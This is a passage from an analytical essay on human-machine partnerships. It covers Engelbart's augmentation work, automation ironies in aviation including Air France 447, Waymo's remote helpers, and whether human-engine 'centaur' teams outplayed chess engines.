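Engelbart had foreseen this piecemeal outcome. He wrote that new equipment would normally enter the market slowly, people would change their habits a little at a time, and demand for more radical tools would build only gradually. Augmentation research was supposed to speed this up. But he underestimated what a single part could do, since the mouse and the link proved well worth having without the rest of the system.

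### Why the rest did not spread

Engelbart blamed the market's preference for products that are easy to learn. In an interview clip on Invisible Revolution's *Ease Of Use*, he complained that "the ease of use idea has just plagued me". At a symposium recorded in *Vannevar Bush Symposium 1995 Closing Panel*, he pointed out that a tricycle is far easier to learn than a bicycle, yet hardly anyone over five rides one. Alan Kay, who had worked on graphical interfaces at Xerox's research centre PARC, agreed. Kay said that PARC had made its overlapping windows as simple as possible for children, who were supposed to progress to something faster. The industry, he said, had copied the children's version for everybody.

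The market explanation fits the pattern in the table, since a new user benefits from a mouse within minutes. Tim Berners-Lee, inventor of the World Wide Web, told the same panel that each step has to be "downhill" for the person taking it. But people accept long training when they can see what they will gain. Many of the office workers who never tried a keyset had spent months learning to touch-type.

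Learning the keyset took only five hours of practice, so the difficulty of learning it can't by itself explain why it failed. The benefit was also small. One-handed typing was slower than using a normal keyboard, and Engelbart and English noted that users tended to switch to the keyboard for anything longer than about ten characters. The keyset mainly saved them from taking the other hand off the mouse. At PARC, the mouse became popular but the keyset didn't, even though, according to Kay, the researchers there "basically loved NLS" and had both devices on every Alto, their experimental personal computer.

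Learning the whole system took longer. Joe had learned only part of it in his 15 hours, and by 1995 Engelbart was talking about 200 hours, which he said was still less than boot camp. Someone who spends 200 hours of a 2,000-hour working year on training has to become about 11% more productive to break even within that year. That would be easy if the real gain were anything like Joe's. But Engelbart had no measured gain to show employers, so they had to commit the training time without evidence that it would be recovered.

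The laboratory also lost its funding and staff. Engelbart had always struggled for support. In the Stanford Oral History Project's *Douglas Engelbart* (1987), he recalled someone advising him around 1957 to keep quiet about his ideas if he wanted SRI to hire him. English left for PARC in 1971 and several others followed, ARPA's funding ended during the 1970s, and SRI sold NLS to Tymshare in 1977. These losses explain why the laboratory's work stopped, but not why nobody else took up the training. The people who left took their knowledge of NLS to PARC, which was well funded and where, Kay said, one goal was to rebuild NLS for networked machines.

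No one seems to have trained one of two equally able groups in the full system and compared their work, so Engelbart's defenders can still argue that the idea never had a fair trial. A moderate gain could therefore have gone undetected. A tenfold gain is much harder to believe, because the laboratory used its own tools and methods for more than ten years, and by Engelbart's own rule a large improvement should have been obvious without careful measurement. Visitors and former staff, however, mostly copied the tools rather than the methods.

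The best explanation is probably a combination of the time needed to learn the tools and the lack of measurements of their benefits. People didn't need a study to see the value of tools that proved useful within minutes, but they did need one to justify a 200-hour course, and bootstrapping was a poor way to produce such a study.

### AI assistants and the trained user

Engelbart and English wrote in 1968 that question answering would greatly help readers but that NLS didn't have it. AI assistants now provide it, and they take requests in ordinary sentences. Engelbart and English had instead expected that significant gains would require users to learn a "broad and sophisticated control-language vocabulary".

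Assistants spread quickly without such a vocabulary. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a national survey in which 39.4% of Americans aged 18 to 64 reported using generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. That was nearly double the adoption rate of personal computers three years after their introduction.

Assistants have removed most of the training people needed to operate the machine, but users still have to judge its answers. This is harder than judging the output of NLS, where a mistake such as deleting the wrong word was visible on the screen. An assistant's fluent prose can make its mistakes hard to notice, and Margondai and colleagues describe automatic acceptance of its answers as the main way human-AI teams fail. The clinicians in Campagner's datasets more often made the opposite mistake and overruled a machine that was right. To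 avoid both mistakes, people need to learn when to trust the machine, and they don't learn this from an easier interface.

It is not yet clear whether using an assistant erodes the knowledge people need for this. In one of the experiments Margondai and colleagues review, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays with an AI assistant, with a search engine or with neither. After the first session, 83% of those with the assistant could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written. Critics have since published a comment on problems in the analysis. Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they used AI, and found that those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. That could mean trust makes people careless, or that people hand over tasks that need little thought.

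Earlier technologies mostly give grounds for optimism. Two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. A third, covering 57 studies and more than 400,000 older adults, linked technology use to a lower risk of cognitive impairment, though people in good mental health probably also find technology easier to use. In 1962 Engelbart wondered how people's habits of mind would change if they had a pocket device that could show any dictionary definition within three seconds, which nearly everyone now carries. A well-known 2011 experiment suggested that people remember less of what they expect to be able to look up, but other researchers have repeatedly failed to reproduce parts of it.

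A student using a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, however, while an AI assistant can compose the whole argument. Margondai and colleagues give this difference as a reason AI might harm skills when calculators didn't, but they say the evidence for it is still early and weak.

Most of these studies compare people who use a tool with people who don't. Engelbart's forecast was about people who train with their tools and rework their methods over years. To test it, researchers would have to compare trained and untrained users of the same assistant, and measure what each group understood as well as what it produced, because Engelbart cared about both. By his standard, a good essay is a poor result if its author can't remember what is in it. He feared that people would use improving technology to automate intellect instead of augmenting it, according to TidBITS's *Douglas Engelbart*.

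## Pilots and operators as handlers of rare events

Engelbart wanted to use machines to extend what people could do, while engineers in aviation had to decide which tasks people should still do. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine colleagues published a research plan for American air traffic control that listed what people and machines each did better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) traces sixty years of argument about the list.

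| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint lights and sounds | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Recognising patterns | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a lot of information for years and recalling the relevant part | Deduction and calculation |
| Reasoning from examples to general principles | Doing many things at once |
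| Exercising judgement | |

Taken literally, the method is to divide a system into functions and give each one to whichever partner does it better. Fitts's group cautioned that nobody could foresee what engineers might build, and that cost, training and maintaining skills mattered too. By 1962 Fitts himself considered the list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan accepted the facts in such lists but objected to comparing people with machines. The comparison requires engineers to describe a person's work in machine terms, such as speed, accuracy and storage. Once they can describe a task that exactly, they can usually build a machine to do it, so the method leads them to "design the man out of the system". Fitts had noticed the same problem a year earlier, writing that if engineers could not build a machine to match a person at some function, this only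 showed that psychologists did not yet understand the function.

De Winter and Dodou reply that the human strengths on the list are abilities nobody could describe mechanically, such as reasoning from examples. This reply is weak, because they also note that machine learning has since given computers a form of such reasoning. They are more convincing when they treat the list as a prediction of what engineers would automate. Machines did take over routine work first, while operators kept diagnosis, planning and decisions, but nothing in the list implied that people would keep those jobs permanently.

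### The forecast about improbable events

The US Air Force began operating SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, in 1958. Radar stations sent data over telephone lines to large computers, which combined it into a picture of the aircraft over a region. Operators used light guns to select aircraft on their screens, identified them and assigned fighters to intercept them. The computers calculated the fighters' courses.

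Licklider mentioned SAGE approvingly as a system in which the computer already suggested courses of action. Elsewhere in the paper, without naming SAGE, he described systems whose operators mainly did what had "proved infeasible to automate". He called these systems "semi-automatic" and did not count them as symbiosis.

Even in a true partnership, Licklider expected people to "handle the very-low-probability situations". He thought this was already one of an operator's most important jobs, because the probabilities of many unlikely events add up. Suppose an aircraft can fail in 1,000 ways, each of which happens once in a million flights. About one flight in 1,000 will then have a failure, so a large airline might have one every day. But a pilot who makes 400 flights a year will meet one only every two and a half years, and any particular one about once in 2,500 years.

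The forecast combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that someone must handle events the designers did not plan for. The second is that a person who spends the rest of the time monitoring a machine will be able to handle them.

Fitts's group accepted the first claim and doubted the second. They wrote that people with little to do become bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep. A controller who had not followed the traffic just before an emergency could not take over sensibly, and a pilot who relied too much on the autopilot might lose some skill at flying by hand. They recommended instead that people do the active work and machines check their work for mistakes, for example by preventing a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of airspace.

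### Bainbridge's ironies

Three decades later, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in detail why the monitor's job tends to go wrong. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from the cockpit.

She argues that a designer who regards operators as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. Operators therefore get an arbitrary collection of tasks. Mostly they watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

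Taking over is a skill that requires practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level in a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. After a long period of watching, the experienced operator may control the process like a beginner and be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from their own corrections. But people usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, when they need more skill than normal.

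Knowledge fades as well, because people recall best what they use often. Someone running a process by hand has a current picture of what it is doing and what it will probably do next. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture, but an operator who has to respond to a sudden failure doesn't have that time. Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have.

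Monitoring is no easier. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without paying attention to them. And if a company installed the computer because it makes faster decisions using more information, a person who has to check those decisions as the computer makes them has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

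Better automation makes failures harder for operators to handle. As failures become rarer, operators get less practice, and the failures that still reach them are the ones the automatic system couldn't deal with. The system can also compensate for a developing fault, which hides the fault from operators until the system can no longer keep up. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training.

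She suggested letting operators take manual control for part of each shift or, failing that, practise on simulators. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She thought the system should shut down automatically where doing so is cheap and simple.

The five-page paper consists mostly of reasoning, and some of the experiments it cites complicate its argument. In one, people controlled a single process better by hand, but an autopilot improved performance in a busier simulated cockpit. In another, pilots reported planning more during emergencies when the autopilot was on, perhaps because it gave them time to think.

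### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Underwater robots recovered the flight recorders two years later, and French investigators used them to reconstruct the handover from autopilot to pilots almost second by second.

The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes before the emergency, with two copilots in charge. At 2:10:05, the autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

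The copilot at the controls raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, losing speed. The airspeed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds. A stall warning started 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and sounded continuously for 54 seconds while the copilot kept pulling the nose up.

The captain returned 97 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. Within moments the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and the stall warning had stopped because the measured speeds were so low that the computers rejected the data as invalid. When the copilot later lowered the nose, correctly, the data became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he responded by raising the nose again. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, and none of the three pilots had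 identified the stall.

Much of this fits Bainbridge's argument. Airliners cruise on autopilot, so pilots get almost no practice flying by hand at high altitude. Neither copilot had been trained in it, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. They had practised stalls in a simulator at around 10,000 feet, where they knew the warning was coming and had prepared their response. In the emergency, the cockpit messages listed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, but did not identify the airspeed failure behind them. The crew never worked out that cause, which they needed to know to choose the right procedure.

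*The ironies of human factors* (2025) builds on Bainbridge to argue that engineers treat variation in human performance as a liability, even though training, procedures and automation all depend on people's ability to adapt. The accident partly supports both views. The airline's procedure for unreliable airspeed could help only if somebody recognised the situation, but a pilot's unexpected reaction also caused the stall.

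The accident is poor evidence that automation had eroded the copilots' skills, though, because they may never have had the skills they needed. It was also atypical. The investigators found that other crews who lost their airspeed readings at cruising height also tended to skip the procedure and dismiss the stall warning, but stayed close to their flight path. In most of these cases the pilots needed only to keep the nose angle and engine power roughly unchanged. A machine could probably have done that too, so Flight 447 is an extreme case of a person making a situation dangerous when it would otherwise have been fine.

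### Which skills fade

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a NASA simulator. The pilots flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach with varying amounts of automation, alongside a copilot who carried out instructions but gave no advice. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight or something else.

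The pilots had mostly kept their ability to fly by hand. Only 2 of the 16 ever practised without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. But when the pilots flew the arrival without either, they missed their assigned altitude by more than 300 feet on only 5 of 48 occasions. They did so once with the autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant.

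Partial automation caused more trouble than no automation during the missed approach. Pilots who steered by hand but used the flight director and automatic throttle strayed more than 10 knots from their assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions, compared with 2 of 32 when they flew without the director.

Casner and colleagues found that the pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with the thinking parts of the job, navigating and recognising instrument faults, than with controlling the aircraft. None of them kept in practice at navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer, and when they had to do it, they missed their assigned altitude on 5 of 32 occasions, by an average of almost 4,700 feet. To test fault recognition, the experimenters switched off the failure alerts and introduced three instrument faults, one of which made every airspeed reading wrong.

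Pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the autopilot was on, and 7% of the time when they flew entirely by hand. If they suddenly had to respond while on autopilot, about one in five would first have to turn their attention back to the aircraft. Pilots whose minds wandered more while using the automation also tended to do worse on the thinking tasks.

These results support Bainbridge's point about knowledge better than her point about manual control. A 1971 study had found the same pattern in pilots who stopped flying for four months. But Casner's team had no earlier scores for their 16 pilots and no comparison group that flew without automation, so they could show that skills were weak but not that they had declined. Nor could they show what will happen to pilots who never learned to fly without automation, because all 16 had. Margondai and colleagues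 still call aviation the best-established template for skill loss under automation, which suggests that the evidence in other fields is even thinner.

### Safer flying with less practice

Flying became much safer as automation spread, even if automation leaves pilots less prepared for emergencies. Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague calculated that the worldwide risk of death fell 39-fold, from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

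Bainbridge could still be right, because accidents can become rarer even as pilots get worse at handling emergencies. Suppose pilots face 100 serious emergencies per million flights and mishandle 2% of them, causing two accidents. If automation then prevents 90 of those emergencies, and the pilots, now out of practice, mishandle 10% of the remaining ten, they cause one accident.

Automation doesn't explain all of the gain, since engines, weather radar and crew training improved over the same decades. Some of it also came from machines that monitor people, as Fitts's group had recommended. From the 1970s, for example, airlines installed devices that warn crews when they are about to fly into the ground.

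Accident statistics also leave out the emergencies that crews handled well. Less than five months before the loss of Flight 447, an Airbus A320 leaving New York hit a flock of geese and lost almost all power in both engines. The pilots landed it on the Hudson River, and everyone survived. Their checklist for losing both engines was written for cruising altitude, so they had to improvise. The landing is good evidence that rare events can require a person, but weaker evidence that someone monitoring automation can handle them, because the engines failed about two minutes after take-off, when both pilots were already busy flying.

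### Fewer pilots and no drivers

Large airliners still fly with at least two pilots. Manufacturers have studied letting one pilot fly the cruise alone while the other rests, and eventually having only one pilot on board. In 2025, researchers on a project for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could yet show that a single pilot in the cruise would be as safe as two. They worried that a lone pilot might fall ill or fall asleep, that nobody would cross-check the pilot's actions, and that a colleague woken in an emergency would need time to become fully alert. The captain of Flight 447 took only 97 seconds to get back to the cockpit, but by then it was probably too late to save the aircraft.

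There is still a safety case for the second pilot, but much of it rests on the first pilot's weaknesses, and machines can compensate for some of those. In December 2025 an automatic emergency system landed a small turboprop in Colorado after the cabin lost pressure, the first time such a system had landed an aircraft outside testing and demonstrations.

Driverless taxi companies have kept people for unusual situations but no longer have someone monitoring each car. When one of Waymo's cars in the United States reaches a situation its software can't resolve, it sends a question to a remote helper. The helper answers or suggests a path, but the car drives itself. In February 2026, Waymo told a US senator that about 70 helpers were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

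This arrangement avoids some of the problems Bainbridge described. Helpers get plenty of practice because they take questions from the whole fleet. A car can also usually stop and wait for an answer, which an aircraft can't. Bainbridge predicted that automated systems would always need substantial human involvement, partly because the public would reject risky systems with no human component. Passengers are willing to ride without a driver, but the companies still need the helpers.

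One helper can serve dozens of cars only if the cars need help at different times. If each helper deals with one car at a time, 70 helpers can assist 2.3% of a 3,000-car fleet at once. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat dead lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, but some cars requested confirmation from a helper first. The helpers fell behind when too many requests arrived at once, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams. Waymo then gave its cars more information about power cuts so they could cross with less delay.

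## Chess: people and engines playing as a team

A partnership between a person and a machine is easier to test in chess than in flying or driving, because the person, the machine and the team can all play one another for a score. Simon and Newell forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue was the first computer to beat a reigning champion in a match, defeating Garry Kasparov in May 1997, 40 years after the forecast.

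The idea of playing as partners is older than that match. In a 1972 article in *New Scientist*, the British AI researcher Donald Michie suggested a new form of "consultation chess", the traditional name for games in which allies confer over their moves. A person would pick promising lines by intuition, and a program would check them for hidden flaws. Dreyfus had recommended much the same division of work in 1965. Michie gave no date and did not forecast how long such a team would be worth having.

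In June 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov played six games of "Advanced Chess" against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Each player had an hour per game and a computer running Fritz 5, an *engine* (a program that plays chess). Kasparov recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the aim was "to create the highest level of chess ever played". The match ended 3–3. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, and he thought the engines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. Fritz did not play on its own, so the match could not show whether the teams were better than the engine alone.

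Players came to call such a team a *centaur*. O'Toole (2026) traced the usage to at least December 2001 in *centaur / reverse centaur*.

### The tournament that two amateurs won

In 2005 the online chess server Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, which anyone could enter with any combination of people and computers. The entrants included several grandmasters, each using more than one computer, and the team behind Hydra, a chess supercomputer. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three computers at once.

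In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone. He found it more remarkable that such a team also beat a strong player with a machine and a worse process. He attributed the amateurs' advantage to their skill at "coaching" their computers to look very deeply into positions.

One tournament is weak evidence for that conclusion. Hydra's sponsor won the next event in the series, in 2006. No one tested the effect of the process separately, for example by having the grandmasters use the amateurs' methods. Cramton and Stephen were weak at ordinary chess but good at running engines, which was the skill the tournament rewarded, and many grandmasters had little practice at it.

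In *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) looked for the same pattern in more tournaments. They compared ordinary, centaur and engine-only chess and found that players' traditional ability no longer gave them an advantage once they could use engines. Some people were still consistently better than others at centaur chess, but this new ability was unrelated, or even negatively related, to their ordinary chess ability.

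The negative relationship may come partly from who chose to enter. A strong player might try centaur chess out of curiosity, while a weak player had little reason to unless they were already good with engines. The weaker players who entered would then tend to be the better engine users, even if the two skills were unrelated in the wider population. The other part of the finding, that knowing chess well did not make someone a good partner for an engine, is harder to explain away and agrees with the result from 2005.

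### What the person did

In *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, Arno Nickel (2014), a correspondence chess grandmaster who directed later freestyle events, described what the person on a team did. The person decided how long to spend on each move, which lines the engines should analyse more deeply, and whether an engine should concentrate on one move or compare several. The person also ran different engines side by side and investigated where they disagreed. When the engines rated several moves equally, the person chose between them using knowledge of how such positions tend to develop.

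Centaurs did much of their work before the game, when they could choose an opening that led to positions the opposing engine was known to play badly. Nickel reported that in the events of 2005 to 2008, centaurs had a larger advantage in round-robins, where they knew their opponents in advance, than when organisers announced the pairings at short notice.

A game from 2014 shows how directing the analysis could help. Black had a winning queen check, but several engines rated the resulting position as a draw because the win depended on sacrificing a rook for a benefit that came about ten moves later. In Nickel's tests, Stockfish needed about three minutes to find the check, and Houdini took 80 minutes to rate it even slightly above other moves. But if someone played the first few obvious moves and let Stockfish continue from there, it found the rook sacrifice in about half a minute. The person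 playing Black trusted the engines' first assessment and chose a different move, and the game was heading for a draw. The opponent, watching another engine, had noticed the check.

Sometimes the person contributed chess knowledge that the engines lacked. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes a game in which the engines of the time recommended a line that won a pawn. The extra pawn was useless because each side would have been left with one bishop, on opposite-coloured squares, and the defender could block the pawns on squares the attacker's bishop could never reach. Jon Edwards instead played a rook move that led to an endgame he could win.

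The person could also weaken the team. Centaurs took time to operate their engines, misread the analysis and sometimes entered the wrong move, while an engine playing alone could calculate without interruption throughout its opponent's thinking time. A person helps the team only if the errors they correct outweigh the good moves they spoil.

### How much better were centaurs?

Chess players measure strength with *Elo ratings*. A player rated *d* points below an opponent expects to score 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. Equally rated players each expect 50%, and a player rated 100 points lower expects 36%. The best human players are rated a little over 2800.

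Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, estimated ratings from the quality of players' moves instead of their results. An engine evaluated the reasonable moves in each position, and a statistical model estimated the rating a player would need to choose moves as good as those played. *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014) rated the centaurs in three freestyle finals of 2007 and 2008 at 3106, and leading engines of the same period, playing alone, at 2985. The 121-point gap corresponds to an expected score of 67% for the centaurs against those engines.

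The engines' games were longer, which affected the comparison. When Regan and colleagues ignored all moves after the 60th, the engines' rating rose to 3056 and the centaurs' hardly changed, at 3112. The gap fell to 56 points, which gives the centaurs an expected score of 58%. This smaller gap was still about 2.6 standard errors from zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Regan's larger 2013 comparison, *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, had more mixed results. It ranked 850 samples of freestyle play alongside 849 samples of engine play from 2005 to 2008. Freestyle play made up 85 of the 100 samples that most often matched the moves chosen by Stockfish 4, a newer engine that none of the players could have used. But freestyle players did slightly worse than the engines on two measures of average error size.

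The measures probably disagree because centaurs steered games into *forcing* positions, in which one move is clearly better than the rest. Any strong player will find the best move more often in such positions. In the 2014 paper, Regan's model predicted that a player rated 3050 would match the analysing engine's choice 65% of the time in the freestyle games but only 59.5% of the time in the engine games. So some of the centaurs' lead in matching moves came from the positions they reached rather than from better choices. But the engines with the lowest average error had more time per game than the centaurs, so that comparison is unfair to the centaurs. Together with the tournament results, these studies make it likely that centaurs were ahead in 2005–2008, but the size of the lead is uncertain.

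Regan and colleagues also rated the leading engines of late 2013 at 3083, close enough to the centaurs' 3106 that the gap could be due to chance. They concluded that the centaurs' lead "does not survive to today", which doesn't quite follow, because a centaur in 2013 would have had the better engines too. A footnote gives more relevant evidence from a preliminary analysis of games in a new tournament that began in February 2014. People still made the games more forcing, but they no longer seemed to improve the quality of play over engines alone.

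### The Freestyle Battle of 2014

In that tournament, the Freestyle Battle, each of the 30 invited players met all the others. In every round, they could play as a centaur or let an engine play alone. After 18 of the 29 rounds, Nickel published the results of the 96 games between centaurs and engines.

| Centaurs' results | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All games | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |
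| With White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
| With Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |
| Against one private engine | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
| Against all other engines | 66 | 20 | 37 | 9 | 58% |

The centaurs led by 53.5 points to 42.5. To convert their score of 55.7% into a rating difference, turn the Elo formula around:

400 × log₁₀(0.557/0.443) ≈ 40 points

An even score would have been 48, and the centaurs scored 5.5 points more. With this mix of wins, draws and losses, the standard error on the total is about 3 points, so the centaurs were 1.8 standard errors above an even score. By the usual convention, that is not quite enough to rule out luck. The data are consistent with anything from no advantage to one of about 84 rating points.

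The centaurs also played White, which moves first, in 54 games and Black in only 42. If they had played each colour equally often, with their scoring rate for each unchanged, they would have scored 54%. That reduces their advantage to about 31 points, or 1.5 standard errors. Nickel noted that 20 of their 24 wins came with White and concluded that they were mainly good at exploiting an advantage from the opening.

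Two participants from Abu Dhabi used a private engine on unusually powerful computers, and it scored evenly against centaurs. Thirty games are too few to show that it was stronger than the other engines. If it was, a better program on a faster computer could already replace whatever the person contributed.

The comparison has other problems. The engines playing "alone" used opening moves that people had prepared, and some participants let the engine play by itself only when they were busy. The people who always played as centaurs may also have been the keenest and best prepared.

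Teams still differed in strength in 2014, however. According to The Week in Chess's *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014), Anson Williams and his helpers won the tournament with 20.5 points from 29 games. About two-thirds of games were draws, so luck alone would typically move an average player's total by about 1.5 points in either direction. Williams's team finished 6 points above an even score, far too much to be luck. The score doesn't show whether the team's advantage came from the people, their opening preparation or their computers.

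### The Ultimate Challenge of 2017

By 2017 the differences had nearly disappeared. That spring the same organisers ran the Ultimate Challenge, a $20,000 tournament. Accounts of its top places conflict. The most repeated version is that an engine called Zor came first and the best centaur, playing as Thomas A. Anderson, came third. In the forum discussion *$20,000 ICUC*, Anderson wrote that only the tie-break had left him third, and a participant who writes as Ozymandias added that another engine player, Soloman, had tied for first.

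Ozymandias also recalculated the ratings after correcting for disconnections and mouse slips. His *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* includes an interim table with Zor at 2600, Soloman at 2594 and three centaurs at 2587 to 2589, excluding a player with only one game. In his later comments, however, he ranked centaurs first and second and Soloman 17th. Engines came out on top in the official standings and centaurs in his corrected ones, but no account gives either side a clear lead.

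The order at the top may have meant very little. About 89% of games were drawn, so luck would typically move a player's total by about 0.7 points over 20 games. In a field of at least 60 equal players, the luckiest would finish with about 11.7 points, slightly more than the 11.5 the leaders had at that stage.

The participants thought the person hardly mattered any more. Thomas Zipproth, who maintained a computer-generated library of openings, wrote in the same *$20,000 ICUC* discussion that most wins had come from mistakes in prepared openings or from games against weak opponents. He added that the best engines on fast computers were often "playing nearly flawless games". Ozymandias still thought a centaur was better than an engine, but by so little that the choice had become "more a question of style than one of strength".

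### Correspondence chess and the shared world title

Correspondence players have days to think about each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines, so all of its serious competitors are centaurs. Their results can show whether one centaur is still better than another, but not whether a centaur is better than an engine alone.

For a long time, some correspondence chess players were clearly better than others. The American Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship in the 1960s, before engines were useful, with 12 more wins than losses. The Russian player Aleksandr Dronov won championships that ended in 2010, 2014 and 2018, when all of his rivals could use strong engines. Repeat wins suggest lasting skill, although former champions also find it easier to qualify for the final.

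Edwards won the 32nd title in 2022 with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. He blamed new neural-network engines, which had arrived within about two years and no longer made the mistakes he used to exploit. He thought people's main remaining hope was to manoeuvre for a very long time behind a fixed pawn structure. Against Sergey Osipov he spent 37 moves forcing one pawn forward. He believed he could force it further, but the rules allow a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. He would have needed more than 50, so he tried something else and drew the game.

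The 33rd championship ran from November 2022 to August 2025, with 17 players and 136 games. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, counted 126 draws and 10 wins. All 10 wins were awarded for games left unfinished when Dronov died during the tournament. The ten players who received them drew all their other games and shared the title. The other six drew every game, including the one against Dronov, and finished half a point behind.

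The federation then struggled to find players. The 34th final started with 15 because Tani could not find 17 who were qualified and willing, and he proposed delaying the 35th until 2027 for the same reason.

### Attempts to bring back winning

In *Not all draws are the same*, Nickel (2025) wrote that around 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments end in draws. In November 2025 he started a 13-player test of a scoring system that separates better draws from worse ones. A win scores 5–0. A draw scores 3–1 if one side finishes with more material, and 2–2 if neither does.

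Another tournament that month made players start from unbalanced openings, as organisers of engine contests already did. *ICCF tries to value draws* (Uski, 2025) quotes one participant who was pleased to play in an event where 99% of games would not be draws. An ICCF event in August 2025 limited each player to one draw offer every ten moves, but this can't help much if the position is a draw anyway.

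Players had been discussing more drastic changes for years. In 2022, Kaan relayed a list of proposals in *The 100 pct draw problem in ICCF (top) correspondence chess*, including removing one of White's pawns and penalising players who repeat a position. In a trial on another server, Black could not castle kingside, but a draw counted as a win for Black. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster and engine developer, warned that even with a tenfold increase, decisive games might still be only a tiny percentage of correspondence games.

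Shuffling the pieces' starting positions, as Chess 960 does, doesn't guarantee a clear winner either. A Chess 960 correspondence final that ended in June 2026, after nearly four years, needed an extra tie-break in favour of the lower-rated player, according to KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026).

If engines were banned, players would choose their own moves again. ICCF's rules committee discussed a separate division without engines, but the *Report of the Rules Director* lists it among the ideas that failed to win a majority. A ban would be hard to enforce because people play from home.

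### How long the advantage lasted

In a passage quoted in *Kasparov on Human and Machine Chess* (2010), Kasparov said that matches between people and machines were interesting for only about ten years, from 1994 to 2004, after which computers were too strong. The period in which a team of people and engines could beat an engine alone came later and seems to have lasted about as long.

The evidence for a centaur advantage is good only for 2005 to 2008. The advantage may have started by 1998, when the best people and the best engines were close in strength and had different weaknesses, but nobody ran a tournament that could have tested this. The estimate for early 2014 is 30 to 40 rating points, with a real chance that the advantage was zero. By 2017 any advantage was too small to detect. Regan and colleagues knew of no comparable freestyle event between 2008 and 2014, so there is no way to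 tell when in those six years most of the advantage disappeared.

The productive partnership in chess therefore probably lasted about nine years if it began in 2005, or 16 if it began in 1998. A very good operator may still have helped a little for perhaps a few more years. This is the pattern Licklider expected, a productive partnership followed by machines that do better alone. His heavily hedged guess of 15 years for the partnership happens to be close.

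### Better engines, or too many draws?

The advantage could have disappeared because engines stopped making mistakes that people could correct. Or people may still improve the moves, but both sides now play so well that the game is drawn anyway. If engines simply got too good, the same could happen in any field where machines are improving. The problem of draws would be specific to chess, since when a doctor or programmer improves on a machine's work, the result is still better.

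Draws can hide a human contribution. In 2014 the centaurs won 24 of their 37 decisive games against engines, or 65%. If they still won 65% of decisive games but 98% of all games were draws, they would score 50.3%, a lead of about 2 rating points. That lead would take some 2,300 games to reach two standard errors, far more than any tournament has. Even if they won every decisive game, they would score only 51%, a lead of about 7 points.

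Edwards's game against Osipov looks like a hidden contribution of this kind, since he had a plan that he thought the engines could not find, and the rules stopped him from finishing it. But this is his own assessment of the plan, and nobody has shown that it would have won.

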